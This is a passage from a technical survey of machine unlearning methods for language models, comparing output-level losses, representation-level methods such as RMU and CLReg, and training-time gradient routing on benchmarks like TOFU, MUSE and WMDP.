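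Anyone who accepts this argument still has to decide which outputs to aim for, because in practice there is no retrained model to copy.

### RKLU: distillation from a modified teacher

Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*, build a target from the original model. Their method, RKLU, is a form of distillation, or training one model to reproduce another's outputs. The same group introduced the design in *RKLD* (2024).

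They first fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set for several more epochs. The tokens whose logits rise are the ones that the forget set supports. With $z_{\text{orig}}$ and $z_{\text{aug}}$ for a token's logit before and after this extra training, the teacher's logit is

$$z_{\text{teacher}}=z_{\text{orig}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;z_{\text{aug}}-z_{\text{orig}}).$$

On TOFU, $\alpha$ is 8. One of the benchmark's fictional authors, Hina Ameen, was born in Karachi. Suppose the original model gives Karachi, Lahore and Islamabad logits of 5, 3 and 2, or probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and the extra training raises Karachi's logit by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The teacher's logit for Karachi is then 8 lower than the original model's, and the probabilities become 0.2%, 73% and 27%. The teacher still predicts a city, and Lahore is still 2.7 times as likely as Islamabad.

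Wang and colleagues found that the teacher is itself a poor unlearned model, because it does badly on paraphrased questions and retained material and needs two models to run. So they train the original model to match the teacher on the forget set, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$. This puts the model being trained first, the reverse of the order in TOFU's retain penalty. Suppose that training has reduced the probability of Karachi to 20% and that the model divides the remaining probability in the same proportions as the teacher. The loss is then 0.76 nats in this order but only 0.21 in the other, so the chosen order penalises the remaining probability on the forgotten answer much more heavily.

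The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. Each cell shows forget quality and, where Wang and colleagues report it, model utility.

| Loss | 1% of authors | 5% of authors | 10% of authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(teacher ‖ new) | 0.48 | 0.00003 | 0.00000001 |
| KL(new ‖ teacher) | 0.97 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| KL(new ‖ teacher) + KL penalty on retained text | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.58 |

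The last row is a direct test of a KL penalty. Adding the penalty raised utility on all three tasks, but forget quality fell on two and rose on one. All the forget-quality values in the last two rows are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. But Wang and colleagues reported each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which a developer could not identify without a retrained model.

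For a copyright test, they used 400 passages from the Harry Potter books and no retain set. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 11.8 to 12.6, while it reached 21.5 under NPO and 1,014 under plain gradient ascent. The model also almost entirely stopped reproducing the books. They warn that these scores are a rough guide, since nobody knows how a Llama model that had never seen Harry Potter would continue the passages.

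RKLU's loss has no term for hidden vectors, so any change in their overlap would be a side effect. Wang and colleagues did not test the hidden vectors.

### JensUn: a different divergence

On the forget set, Singh and colleagues do not try to imitate a retrained model. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea" and to reproduce the original model's distribution on the retain set. Both parts use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

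$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

which gives the same value in either order and never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$, whereas KL has no upper limit.

The limit on the loss is only part of the explanation, because the KL loss towards a fixed answer has bounded gradients too. If $q_k$ is the model's probability for the target token, the absolute values of the gradient on the logits add up to $2(1-q_k)$, as they do in gradient ascent. For JSD they add up to

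$$q_k(1-q_k)\ln\frac{1+q_k}{q_k},$$

which is never more than about 0.31. More important is where each sum is large. At $q_k=0.001$ it is 1.998 for KL and 0.007 for JSD. The original model almost never answers a factual question with "No idea", so KL training starts at nearly full strength, while the retain term's gradient is still zero. JSD starts with very small steps. By the time its forget gradient has grown, the model has moved slightly away from the original and the retain term has a gradient of its own.

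To test this, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions about minor historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a forget question as forgotten only if the model failed on all of its many rewordings. Llama-3.2-3B began with 76% accuracy on the forget questions and 60.1% on the retain questions.

With JensUn, the two accuracies were 0% and 56.0%. With KL in place of JSD, they were 1% and 51.3%. The quality of ordinary answers differed more. A judge model compared each unlearned model with the original, with a score of 0.5 meaning equal quality, and JensUn scored 0.48 while the KL version scored 0.36. This comparison changes the divergence on both sets at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty on retained text.

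JensUn protected knowledge outside its retain set less well. On a second benchmark, the model had to forget ten famous people, and the questions testing retained facts were unrelated to the retain set. Forget accuracy fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on the retained facts also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%.

### EASE: correcting the predictions

Cong and colleagues object to fixed targets of this kind because "No idea" is the right target only where a retrained model would give that answer. Many answers are supported by both the forget set and the retain set, and a method that suppresses them removes something the model should keep.

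They prove a lower bound on the damage. Suppose the retrained model gives a set of answers a total probability of $\rho$, and unlearning forces that total down to $\alpha$ or less, with $\alpha<\rho$. Then for some set of answers, the two models' probabilities differ by at least $\rho-\alpha$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)\ge\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\alpha}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\rho=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the divergence from the retrained model is at least 0.78 nats, however well the rest of the distribution fits. If the method suppresses too few answers instead, it leaves paraphrases of the forgotten content unsuppressed.

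Their alternative, EASE, estimates how much the forget set contributes to each answer. With $p$ for the original model, the exact contribution is

$$\Delta(y,x)=\ln p(y\mid x)-\ln r(y\mid x),$$

and subtracting it from $\ln p$ gives the retrained model by definition. The difficulty is to estimate $\Delta$ without $r$. EASE uses two small assistant models, both cut-down copies of the original:

- The deletion assistant learns the forget set and the retained examples closest to it in meaning.
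- The compensation assistant learns only those close retained examples.

A second loss term pushes each assistant towards uniform predictions on the data outside its role. At every token, EASE computes

$$z_{\text{new}}=z_{\text{orig}}-\beta^{-}z^{-}+\beta^{+}z^{+},$$

where $z^-$ and $z^+$ are the logits of the deletion and compensation assistants and the two $\beta$ values are positive constants. The subtraction weakens the forgotten answers along with similar retained ones, and the addition restores the retained ones. If the estimated contribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one for every answer, apart from a constant that cancels out, the divergence from the retrained model is at most $2\varepsilon$ nats. That is reassuring only if $\varepsilon$ is known to be small, and checking it would require the retrained model.

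EASE doesn't change the original model's weights, so the model computes the same hidden vectors for a given text, retains the information in the forget set, and remains just as entangled. If the argument from behavioural equivalence is right, this does not matter for a hosted service. But anyone who ran the model without its assistants would get the forgotten answers back.

On TOFU, EASE had the best combined score of all the unlearning methods in five of six settings. Its score for Llama-2-7B on the 1% task was 0.67, higher than the retrained model's 0.64, so the combined score does not measure closeness to retraining. A more relevant test, on the 5% task, compared each method's distribution of truth ratios with the retrained model's. The KL divergence was 0.016 nats for EASE, 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. (ULD is Ji and colleagues' own method, which also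 subtracts a small model's logits.) The 95% intervals for EASE (0.013–0.078) and ULD (0.025–0.132) overlap.

Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 prompts that each ask about one forgotten and one retained author. They report 22% less leakage for EASE than for ULD, measured by word overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten answers. The overlap is 0.245 for EASE, 0.315 for ULD and 0.282 for the retrained model. By Cong and colleagues' own standard, ULD is slightly closer to the retrained model on this measure, and EASE lowers the overlap too far.

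This method lets a developer ignore hidden vectors, but the developer still needs to know which retained material resembles the forget set. When Cong and colleagues trained the assistants on 40 randomly chosen retained examples instead of the 40 closest to the forget set, the combined score fell from 0.59 to 0.34, mostly because the model lost knowledge it was meant to keep.

### Protecting closely related material

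Two other methods start from this resemblance. EGUP, from Liu and colleagues, gives each forget example its own weight in the forget loss. It averages the hidden vectors of each example's tokens, takes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between the result and the average for the retain set, and sets

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(k\,e^{-s_i}\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(k\,e^{-s_j}\big)} .$$

With $k=10$, two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. The example closer to the retained data gets the gentler treatment, because a retrained model would probably do well on it anyway. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite rule, but the algorithm and the explanation in the text agree on this one.)

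Liu and colleagues also designed EGUP to determine when unlearning should stop. They give GPT-4o example questions with answers from a model that never saw the relevant facts, then prompt it to guess how such a model would answer the forget questions. For an author whose genre was French literature, the uninformed model answered "alternate history" and GPT-4o guessed "science fiction". During unlearning, the loss on GPT-4o's guess serves as a reference, and a penalty is meant to discourage the loss on the true answer from rising above it.

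EGUP's gains on TOFU are large with one base method. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of the authors, EGUP raised the forget quality of NPO with cross-entropy from 0.00008 to 0.96 and utility from 0.59 to 0.62. With plain gradient ascent as the base method, forget quality stayed at 0.00001. The NPO baseline may be unusually weak, since Wang and colleagues report 0.39 for the same combination and task, though at its best epoch. On MUSE, EGUP with NPO and cross-entropy had mixed results, as the score for retained knowledge rose from 37.5 to 46.5 on the news half but fell from 43.9 to 38.8 on the books half.

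EGUP measures overlap, but its weights do not reduce it, and another term in its loss seems to increase it. In the algorithm as Liu and colleagues state it, minimising this term makes a forget example's vector more similar to the retained average and less similar to its own previous value, although they intend the term to keep the changes smooth.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, present a method in two phases at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested it on classifiers of images and toxic text, with no KL penalty, so it bears on language models only by analogy. They divide the retain set into an adjacent part that resembles the forget set and a remote part that doesn't. The first phase raises the forget loss $L_F$ while holding the remote loss $L_{\text{rem}}$ at its starting value. With $c$ for the change in the remote loss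 since the start, it minimises the augmented Lagrangian

$$-L_F+\lambda c+\frac{\mu}{2}c^2 .$$

After each step, the multiplier $\lambda$ changes by $\mu c$. With their setting of $\mu=10$, a remote loss 0.02 above its starting value raises $\lambda$ by 0.2. The weight on protection therefore keeps growing while the remote loss is above its starting value, whereas the usual KL penalty has a fixed weight that someone has to choose.

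This phase damages the adjacent examples, and the second phase repairs them. It takes the gradient $g$ of the adjacent loss and removes every component that lies along the gradients of the forget and remote losses. To first order, the repair then leaves both of those losses unchanged. It lowers the adjacent loss by

$$\eta\left(\|g\|^2-\|g_{\parallel}\|^2\right),$$

where $g_{\parallel}$ is the part removed. If the removed part is 90% as long as $g$, then 19% of the possible improvement remains, and at 99% only 2% does. The method finds whatever room the overlap leaves and does not create more.

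Holding the average forget loss steady turned out to be insufficient. Two forget images with losses of 5 and 5 have the same average as two with losses of 0.1 and 9.9, but the model now classifies one of them correctly. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen, and added a term based on the Wasserstein-2 distance. Here it compares the forget examples' losses before and after the repair, both sorted by size:

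$$W_2=\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

In the two-image example, this distance is 4.9. The term acts on a list of losses, unlike the Wasserstein measure of entanglement, which acts on hidden vectors.

In one test, a classifier that sorts images into 20 broad groups had to forget aquarium fish but not other kinds of fish. Test accuracy fell from 90% to 2.3% on aquarium fish but only from 80% to 78.2% on the other fish. A competing method based on distillation also made the model forget aquarium fish, but left it with 2.8% accuracy on the other fish. Without the Wasserstein term, the model recognised 19% of the aquarium fish in its training data.

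So a method can separate closely related material very sharply in its outputs without any explicit term for representations, but it is less clear whether it should. The correct label for an aquarium fish in this test is "fish". A model retrained without aquarium fish would still have seen four other kinds, and would probably label many aquarium fish correctly. Cheng and colleagues state that they want the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, not similarity to a retrained model. That goal makes sense in their test on toxic text, where the labels to forget were wrong, but in the fish test it probably pushes accuracy well below that of a retrained model.

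*SAUL* (2026) reverses the roles in the constraint by minimising the retain loss and requiring only that the forget loss reach a chosen level. If that level were the retrained model's forget loss, the constraint would not require more forgetting than retraining produces, but the retrained model is still unavailable, so its loss is unknown.

### Finite tests and the penalty's target

The argument from behavioural equivalence holds only if the two models match on every prompt, but experiments test very few. Suppose one prompt in a thousand still brings out a forgotten fact. A test with 400 random prompts would miss all of these prompts 67% of the time, and someone who wants the fact will choose prompts deliberately.

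This is a practical problem. When Singh and colleagues tested unlearned models on reworded questions, and on questions with a few unrelated questions and answers in front, measured accuracy on the forget set rose by up to 43 percentage points. Wang and colleagues asked a model trained to say "I don't know" where Hina Ameen was born, and it replied that it was unable to answer. When they gave it the opening words of the answer instead, its most probable continuation was "karachi". (RKLU's five most probable continuations were all other cities in Pakistan.)

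A defender of the view can reply that these models had never matched a retrained model's outputs, so the failures count against the methods and the tests, not the goal. That seems right. But it also means that a high forget quality on TOFU is fairly weak evidence of a match, because the score covers only one kind of question about one set of authors.

The KL penalty has a further problem, because its target is the original model. Cong and colleagues point out that some of the original's predictions on retained prompts may themselves depend on the forget set. Let $d$ be total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. By the triangle inequality,

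$$d(q,r)\ge d(p,r)-d(p,q).$$

If the original and retrained models are 0.10 apart on some retained prompt and the penalty keeps the unlearned model within 0.02 of the original, the unlearned model is at least 0.08 from the retrained one. A stricter penalty raises this minimum distance.

How much this matters depends on the data. On the news half of MUSE, Liu and colleagues report retained-knowledge scores of 55.2 for the original model and 55.0 for the retrained one, so the original is a good substitute, at least on average. On the books half, the scores are 66.9 and 74.5, so a model with zero penalty would still score almost eight points below the retrained one. The penalty gives no target on forget prompts, so any likeness to a retrained model there has to come from the forget loss.

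The argument also assumes that users have access only to the model's outputs. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can read the hidden vectors or train the model further. Even if the model is hosted, its developer may fine-tune it further before the next release. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the KL version of JensUn on unrelated data, its accuracy on the forget questions rose from 1% to 40%.

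## The view that internal representations must be separated

When fine-tuning on unrelated data brings back forgotten answers, the weights must still have held those answers after unlearning, even though the outputs no longer showed them. Some researchers think this is to be expected from methods that work on outputs. Tang and Khanna call such methods suppressors because they make the forgotten answer improbable but leave the concept in the hidden representations, mixed with knowledge the model should keep. The model may then leak the concept, or struggle to unlearn it without damaging neighbouring knowledge. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, likewise object that many methods change a model's responses without removing the knowledge encoded in its parameters. Both groups conclude that the loss should act on the hidden vectors.

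The argument combines two claims, that the concept persists (residual knowledge) and that it is mixed with other things (entanglement). A network can keep its representations of biology text well apart from those of other text and still retain all its biology knowledge, as the models trained on Wikipedia did. So for this view to hold, separating the vectors must also make forgetting more selective or longer lasting.

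### Representation misdirection

The best-known method of this kind is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. It works as follows:

1. Choose a fairly early layer (the seventh in Zephyr-7B) and keep a frozen copy of the model.
2. Draw a random vector with entries between 0 and 1, scale it to length one, and keep this vector $u$ fixed throughout training.
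3. On forget text, push every token's hidden vector at that layer towards $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the length of the target.
4. On retained text, hold every token's hidden vector close to its value in the frozen copy.
5. Update only the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

With $h(t)$ for the current vector of token $t$ and $h_0(t)$ for the frozen one, the loss is

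$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\in F}\,\|h(t)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in R}\,\|h(t)-h_0(t)\|^2 .$$

For Zephyr, $c$ is 6.5 and $\alpha$ is 1,200, so if the retained vectors all move by 0.1, the loss rises by 12. The second term does the same job as a KL penalty, but it applies inside the network. (The target is less random than it sounds. Since no entry of $u$ is negative, two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.)

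An earlier version of RMU steered the hidden vectors of hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered and that the benefit came from making the vectors longer, which later layers can't process properly. They therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that the steering works by lowering the model's confidence in its next tokens, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

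Dang and colleagues also found RMU less effective in middle and later layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes their variant, Adaptive RMU, which makes the target's length proportional to that of the original vector. Adaptive RMU works at most layers. A fixed $c$ is probably too small where the vectors are already long.

Li and colleagues compared RMU with two methods that use KL divergence. LLMU applies a KL penalty on normal text. SCRUB raises the divergence from the original model on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 25.

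| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |

This is strong evidence for RMU as a method but weaker evidence against KL penalties, because the methods also differ in their forget losses. Li and colleagues had to adapt both comparison methods to the task, and SCRUB was designed for image classifiers.

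RMU was much less precise near the forgotten subject. In the larger model Yi-34B, accuracy on college biology fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%, but accuracy on virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, below the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers used RMU to make Zephyr forget the law questions in MMLU, accuracy on jurisprudence, which was meant to be kept, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. The retain set in the biosecurity experiment was general Wikipedia text, so the loss had no term to preserve knowledge of virology. The researchers had collected benign biology papers for this purpose but found that RMU worked better without them, because retained text close to the forget set partly taught the model the forgotten material again.

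A loss on hidden vectors does not by itself separate closely related material. RMU, for example, has no term that compares forget vectors with retained ones. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for perturbing all features alike, even where the knowledge to be forgotten overlaps with the knowledge to be retained.

It is also doubtful that RMU removes the knowledge. Linear probes recovered little, but Li and colleagues note that changing only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, it regained its performance on the WMDP questions. They designed RMU for hosted models, which users can't fine-tune this way.

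### KUDA

KUDA, from Fang and colleagues, pushes forget vectors away from where they started instead of towards a random target. Let $d$ be the cosine similarity between a forget example's current and original representations, and let $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The forget loss is

$$L_F=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta(1-d)\big)\big].$$

As in NPO, the push to change the model weakens as the model changes. The derivative with respect to $d$ starts at 1. When the similarity reaches zero, the derivative has fallen to 0.24 if $\beta=2$ but only to 0.95 if $\beta=0.1$.

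Fang and colleagues rejected the usual output-level penalties for retained text. KL divergence compares probability distributions, and hidden vectors are not probability distributions, so they instead penalise each vector's distance from the original. They also project each update onto directions that retained text hardly uses. A strict projection blocked much of the forgetting because the forget text depends on some of the same directions, so they relaxed it with an adjustable threshold. A tighter threshold preserves more general knowledge but removes less of the target. A KL penalty has the same limit when forget and retain text rely on the same weights.

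KUDA and RMU performed almost equally on Zephyr. On the newer Qwen3-8B, which originally scored 73.0% on MMLU, KUDA lowered average WMDP accuracy to 27.1% with MMLU at 68.9%, while RMU lowered it only to 35.3% with MMLU at 60.0%. Fang and colleagues also repeated the Zephyr experiment with harmless text from neighbouring fields as the retain set. At similar levels of forgetting, MMLU was 54.5% for KUDA and 51.9% for RMU.

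### The contrastive regulariser

Tang and Khanna's method, CLReg, has an explicit term for the relation between forget and retain vectors. It is an addition to an existing unlearning loss:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{retain}}+\gamma L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{CL}} .$$

The contrastive term $L_{\mathrm{CL}}$ compares three vectors. Each is the average of the last-layer hidden vectors over a text's tokens, scaled to length one.

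- The anchor $a$ comes from a forget example. Random dropout sets some of its hidden values to zero, usually about a tenth of them.
- The positive $p$ comes from a paraphrase of the same example, with its own random dropout. For TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer stayed the same. MUSE has no paraphrases, so there the positive is the same passage with different dropout.
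- The negative $n$ comes from a retained example, without dropout. Each anchor has 32 negatives at every step.

No labels are needed beyond the division into forget and retain sets. The loss is small when the anchor is more similar to its paraphrase than to the retained text:

$$L_{\mathrm{CL}}=-2\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{a\cdot p-a\cdot n}{\tau}\right)\right].$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the pressure fades. With $\tau=0.5$, a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to a retained example gives a loss of 0.60. If the similarity to the retained example falls to zero, the loss falls to 0.15. Tang and Khanna also tried InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss based on identifying the true partner among many candidates, and symmetric versions in which retained examples also serve as anchors.

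### The one-step argument and its conditions

To explain why this should reduce entanglement, Tang and Khanna analyse one gradient step on the anchor, with the other two vectors held fixed. Write $m=a\cdot p-a\cdot n$. The step gives

$$a'=a+2\eta\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac m\tau\right)(p-n),$$

which moves the anchor towards its paraphrase and away from the retained example. Its dot product with the retained example changes by

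$$a'\cdot n-a\cdot n=2\eta\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac m\tau\right)(p\cdot n-1).$$

Since $p$ and $n$ have length one, this is negative unless $p=n$. In the example above, if $p\cdot n$ is also 0.8 and $\eta=0.1$, the dot product falls from 0.8 to about 0.782.

The result holds for the dot product but not always for cosine similarity. The two are equal only for vectors of length one, and the step changes the anchor's length. For example, if the anchor, the retained example and the paraphrase are unit vectors at 10°, 0° and −10°, a step of $0.1\,(p-n)$ lowers the dot product between the anchor and the retained example from 0.985 to 0.983, as the formula implies. But the step also shortens the anchor, and the angle between the two shrinks to about 9°, because the retained example lies between the anchor and the paraphrase. For small steps, the angle can't shrink if the anchor's similarity to the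 retained example is positive and its similarity to the paraphrase is at least as high, which is probably the usual case.

With many negatives there is a further condition. Let $\bar n$ be the average of the negatives, weighted towards those most similar to the anchor. The anchor's dot product with $\bar n$ falls only if

$$\cos(p,\bar n)<\|\bar n\| .$$

Tang and Khanna checked this during training and found that it held for 94% of anchor updates (16,660 of 17,728). They call it an empirical regularity, not a guarantee.

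A larger gap is that the analysis doesn't cover real training, where an optimiser changes the weights over many steps and each change moves the anchor, the paraphrase and the retained examples together. The final step of the analysis, from lower similarity to greater separation, also assumes a separation measure that depends only on the average cost between the groups. None of the three reported overlap measures has this property. Whether CLReg reduces entanglement therefore has to be measured.

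### Measured separation and its effect on forgetting

Adding CLReg lowered the variance entanglement score. On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 20.24 with SimNPO alone and 5.90 with SimNPO and CLReg. On the news half of MUSE, it fell from 92.18 to 11.09. The reduction was smaller with NPO on TOFU, from 22.31 to 17.28. Two-dimensional plots of the vectors suggest that the forget examples accounted for most of the movement, but this is only a rough indication because the plotting method doesn't preserve distances.

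Tang and Khanna combined CLReg with five output-level objectives: gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, a self-distillation method (UnDIAL) and a constrained-optimisation method (PDU). They did not include gradient ascent with a KL penalty, so their results are evidence about output-level losses in general.

Their main measure is the unlearning score. For each forgetting metric, they calculate how far the value has moved from the original model's towards the retrained model's, capped at 1. They take the harmonic mean of these results, then the harmonic mean of that figure and the measure of retained knowledge. CLReg raised the unlearning score for all five objectives on two TOFU models, both halves of MUSE and the cybersecurity part of WMDP. For SimNPO on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across three training runs. Scores on general tests of mathematics,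 code and reasoning stayed within the margin of error.

These results should be read with some caution because CLReg's settings were chosen separately for each case after the original methods had been tuned, which gives CLReg an extra chance to do well. In a check on 16 combinations, though, 14 still beat the original method. CLReg's results are weaker on TOFU's own measure, forget quality. Of the ten combinations with CLReg on the two TOFU models, only gradient difference on the smaller model passed the usual threshold of 0.05, with a value of 0.52. On WMDP, SimNPO with CLReg scored 0.674, about the same as RMU's 0.677.

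These gains don't establish that separation was the cause, because the contrastive term and the forget loss acted at the same time. Tang and Khanna therefore ran a two-stage experiment on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, separating the representations before they applied any forgetting objective. Compared with a control with the same amount of computation, the unlearning score rose from 0.734 to 0.771 for SimNPO and from 0.654 to 0.704 for NPO.

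This is the best evidence for the view, because the model's representations were already separated when forgetting began. But it comes from one model on one benchmark, and the gains were fairly small. The contrastive term also draws paraphrases of the same question together, which might by itself help forgetting carry over from one wording to another.

Two other results make it less clear what the separation does. SimNPO scored 0.724 without CLReg, 0.803 with one negative per anchor and 0.807 with 32. With eight negatives, the score was 0.811 when they were the retained examples most similar to the anchor and 0.799 when they were the least similar. If the benefit came mainly from pulling forgotten facts away from their closest retained neighbours, the choice of neighbours should matter more. Tang and Khanna conclude that only the overall strength of the repulsion matters, and that even this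 does not affect the score much.

The choice of layer also makes the contrast with output-level methods less clear. RMU works best in early layers, but CLReg worked best at the last layer, and regularising earlier layers lowered the unlearning score. The logits are computed almost directly from the last layer's vectors, so a term that reshapes those vectors is closer to an output-level loss than talk of removing concepts suggests, though its gradient does reach the earlier layers.

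CLReg protected retained knowledge most clearly when deletion requests arrived one after another. Over four successive requests on MUSE news, the retained-knowledge score fell from 0.475 to 0.298 under SimNPO, but only from 0.423 to 0.410 with CLReg. However, the forgetting score rose from 0.556 to 1.0 under SimNPO and fell from 0.839 to 0.604 with CLReg, so the overall scores after the fourth request were similar (0.460 for SimNPO and 0.489 for CLReg).

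### Relearning

If the concept is really gone, a little fine-tuning should not restore it. Tang and Khanna tested this on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B by fine-tuning unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forget examples for up to 64 steps. They measured the probability of the correct answers across the whole forget set. Recovery is the fraction of the gap in this probability between the unlearned and original models that fine-tuning closes.

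SimNPO without CLReg regained 53% of the gap within 32 steps. CLReg slowed recovery for two of the three methods tested but did not prevent it for any of the three. It lowered SimNPO's recovery, averaged over the checkpoints, from about 0.33 to 0.23, with a drop in all three training runs. But by 64 steps, the curves with and without CLReg had converged.

Separation made relearning slower, which supports the claim that it makes forgetting more durable, at least for SimNPO. The result doesn't support the stronger claim that working on representations removes the concept. Tang and Khanna accept this and warn against treating a model unlearned this way as equivalent to one that never saw the data.

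### Training time and over-unlearning

CLReg needs an extra forward pass for the paraphrases. This adds 34–49% to training time for most methods, or about a minute in these experiments, and more for UnDIAL because of how the code handles it.

Over-unlearning is a more serious drawback. On MUSE news, adding CLReg moved PrivLeak from −88 to +100 for gradient difference and from −91 to +89 for SimNPO. The table shows how the weight $\lambda$ on the contrastive term affected gradient difference.

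| $\lambda$ | Forget score | Retained knowledge | PrivLeak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.552 | 0.467 | −87.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.553 | 0.469 | −78.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.466 | +25.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.758 | 0.455 | +89.0 |
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.410 | +99.7 |
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.326 | +91.5 |

Leakage almost disappears at some setting between 0.1 and 0.3, and Tang and Khanna recommend 0.2 to 0.3 where privacy matters most. But a developer would need a retrained model to find that setting directly.

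The default of $\lambda=1$ also damages the answers to forget questions. For SimNPO on TOFU, a gibberish detector gave the answers an average probability of being clean of 0.87 without CLReg and 0.59 with it. The most common four-token sequence made up 47% of all such sequences, up from 6% without CLReg. At $\lambda=0.3$ the answers were slightly cleaner than without CLReg and recovery was slowest, but the unlearning score was a little lower (0.766 against 0.785). That score can be high for any text that avoids the forgotten answer, including nonsense.

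### Separation and the retrained model

One objection is that gathering the forgotten material in its own region may make it easier for anyone with the weights to find. A retrained model probably has no such region, as the example of the invented novelist suggests, so a very low entanglement score may mean that the unlearned model differs from a retrained one. The sensible target would be the retrained model's own score, but CLReg's loss does not stop the separation at that point.

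Tang and Khanna reply that CLReg isn't meant to remove knowledge on its own. It separates the knowledge so that the forget loss can then remove it with less damage to the representations around it. They judge success by whether the model behaves like a retrained one, and argue that its representations need not stay close to the retrained model's. The removed knowledge was slower to recover with CLReg, which should not have happened if CLReg had merely made the knowledge easier to separate. They also suggest that later methods could remove the separated region altogether.

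The slower recovery reasonably addresses the concern about fine-tuning, though only two of the three methods showed it, but it doesn't address detection. Someone who can read hidden vectors might still identify which inputs the developer wanted forgotten, and PrivLeak would not detect this because it uses only output probabilities. RMU has a more obvious version of the same weakness. On Yi-34B, the hidden vectors for hazardous text became far longer than normal after about 200 training steps, so their length alone could identify them. This may not matter for hazardous knowledge, since a developer can openly say it removed virology, but if a person asked a company to delete their data, a detectable mark on their name would itself disclose information about them.

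## The view that entanglement is settled when the model is trained

Researchers who favour a loss on outputs and those who favour a loss on hidden vectors both start from a trained model. A third group thinks this is too late. In ordinary training every document can update every weight, so the material to forget and the material to keep share weights before anyone requests a deletion. On this view, training largely determines how much the two overlap, and the remedy is to change how the model is trained or how its data is prepared.

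Most of the work behind this view builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They point out that models pruned after training to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly, perhaps because it is hard to find the part of a trained network that holds the concept. Gradient routing avoids this search by choosing in advance which part of the network will learn the concept.

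### Gradient routing and SGTM

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients that determine how each weight should change. Gradient routing does not change the forward pass, but multiplies the gradients in the backward pass by masks that depend on the training example. A developer might, for instance, let biology text change only one small region of the network, then delete that region after training.

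Cloud and colleagues argue that labels are never complete, and that routing copes with the gaps through an effect they call absorption. This is their case for routing over using the same labels to filter the training data, which seems simpler. In one test, they routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the hidden vector. After training, the same entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Their explanation is that a region trained on labelled text also helps to predict related unlabelled text, which reduces the prediction error on that text and so weakens the training signal for other weights to learn the same thing.

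Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is a stricter version. It reserves a few weights in every layer for the forget domain. In their Wikipedia model, these belong to one of the 32 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. SGTM then treats training text in three ways:

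| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as forget | Normal | Gradients of all other weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as retain | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | All others |
| Everything else | Normal | Normal | All |

The backward mask keeps forget text from changing the shared weights. The forward mask trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does little harm. Forget text still passes through the whole network, and predicting it still draws on shared knowledge such as grammar, so SGTM should reduce the overlap but not eliminate it.

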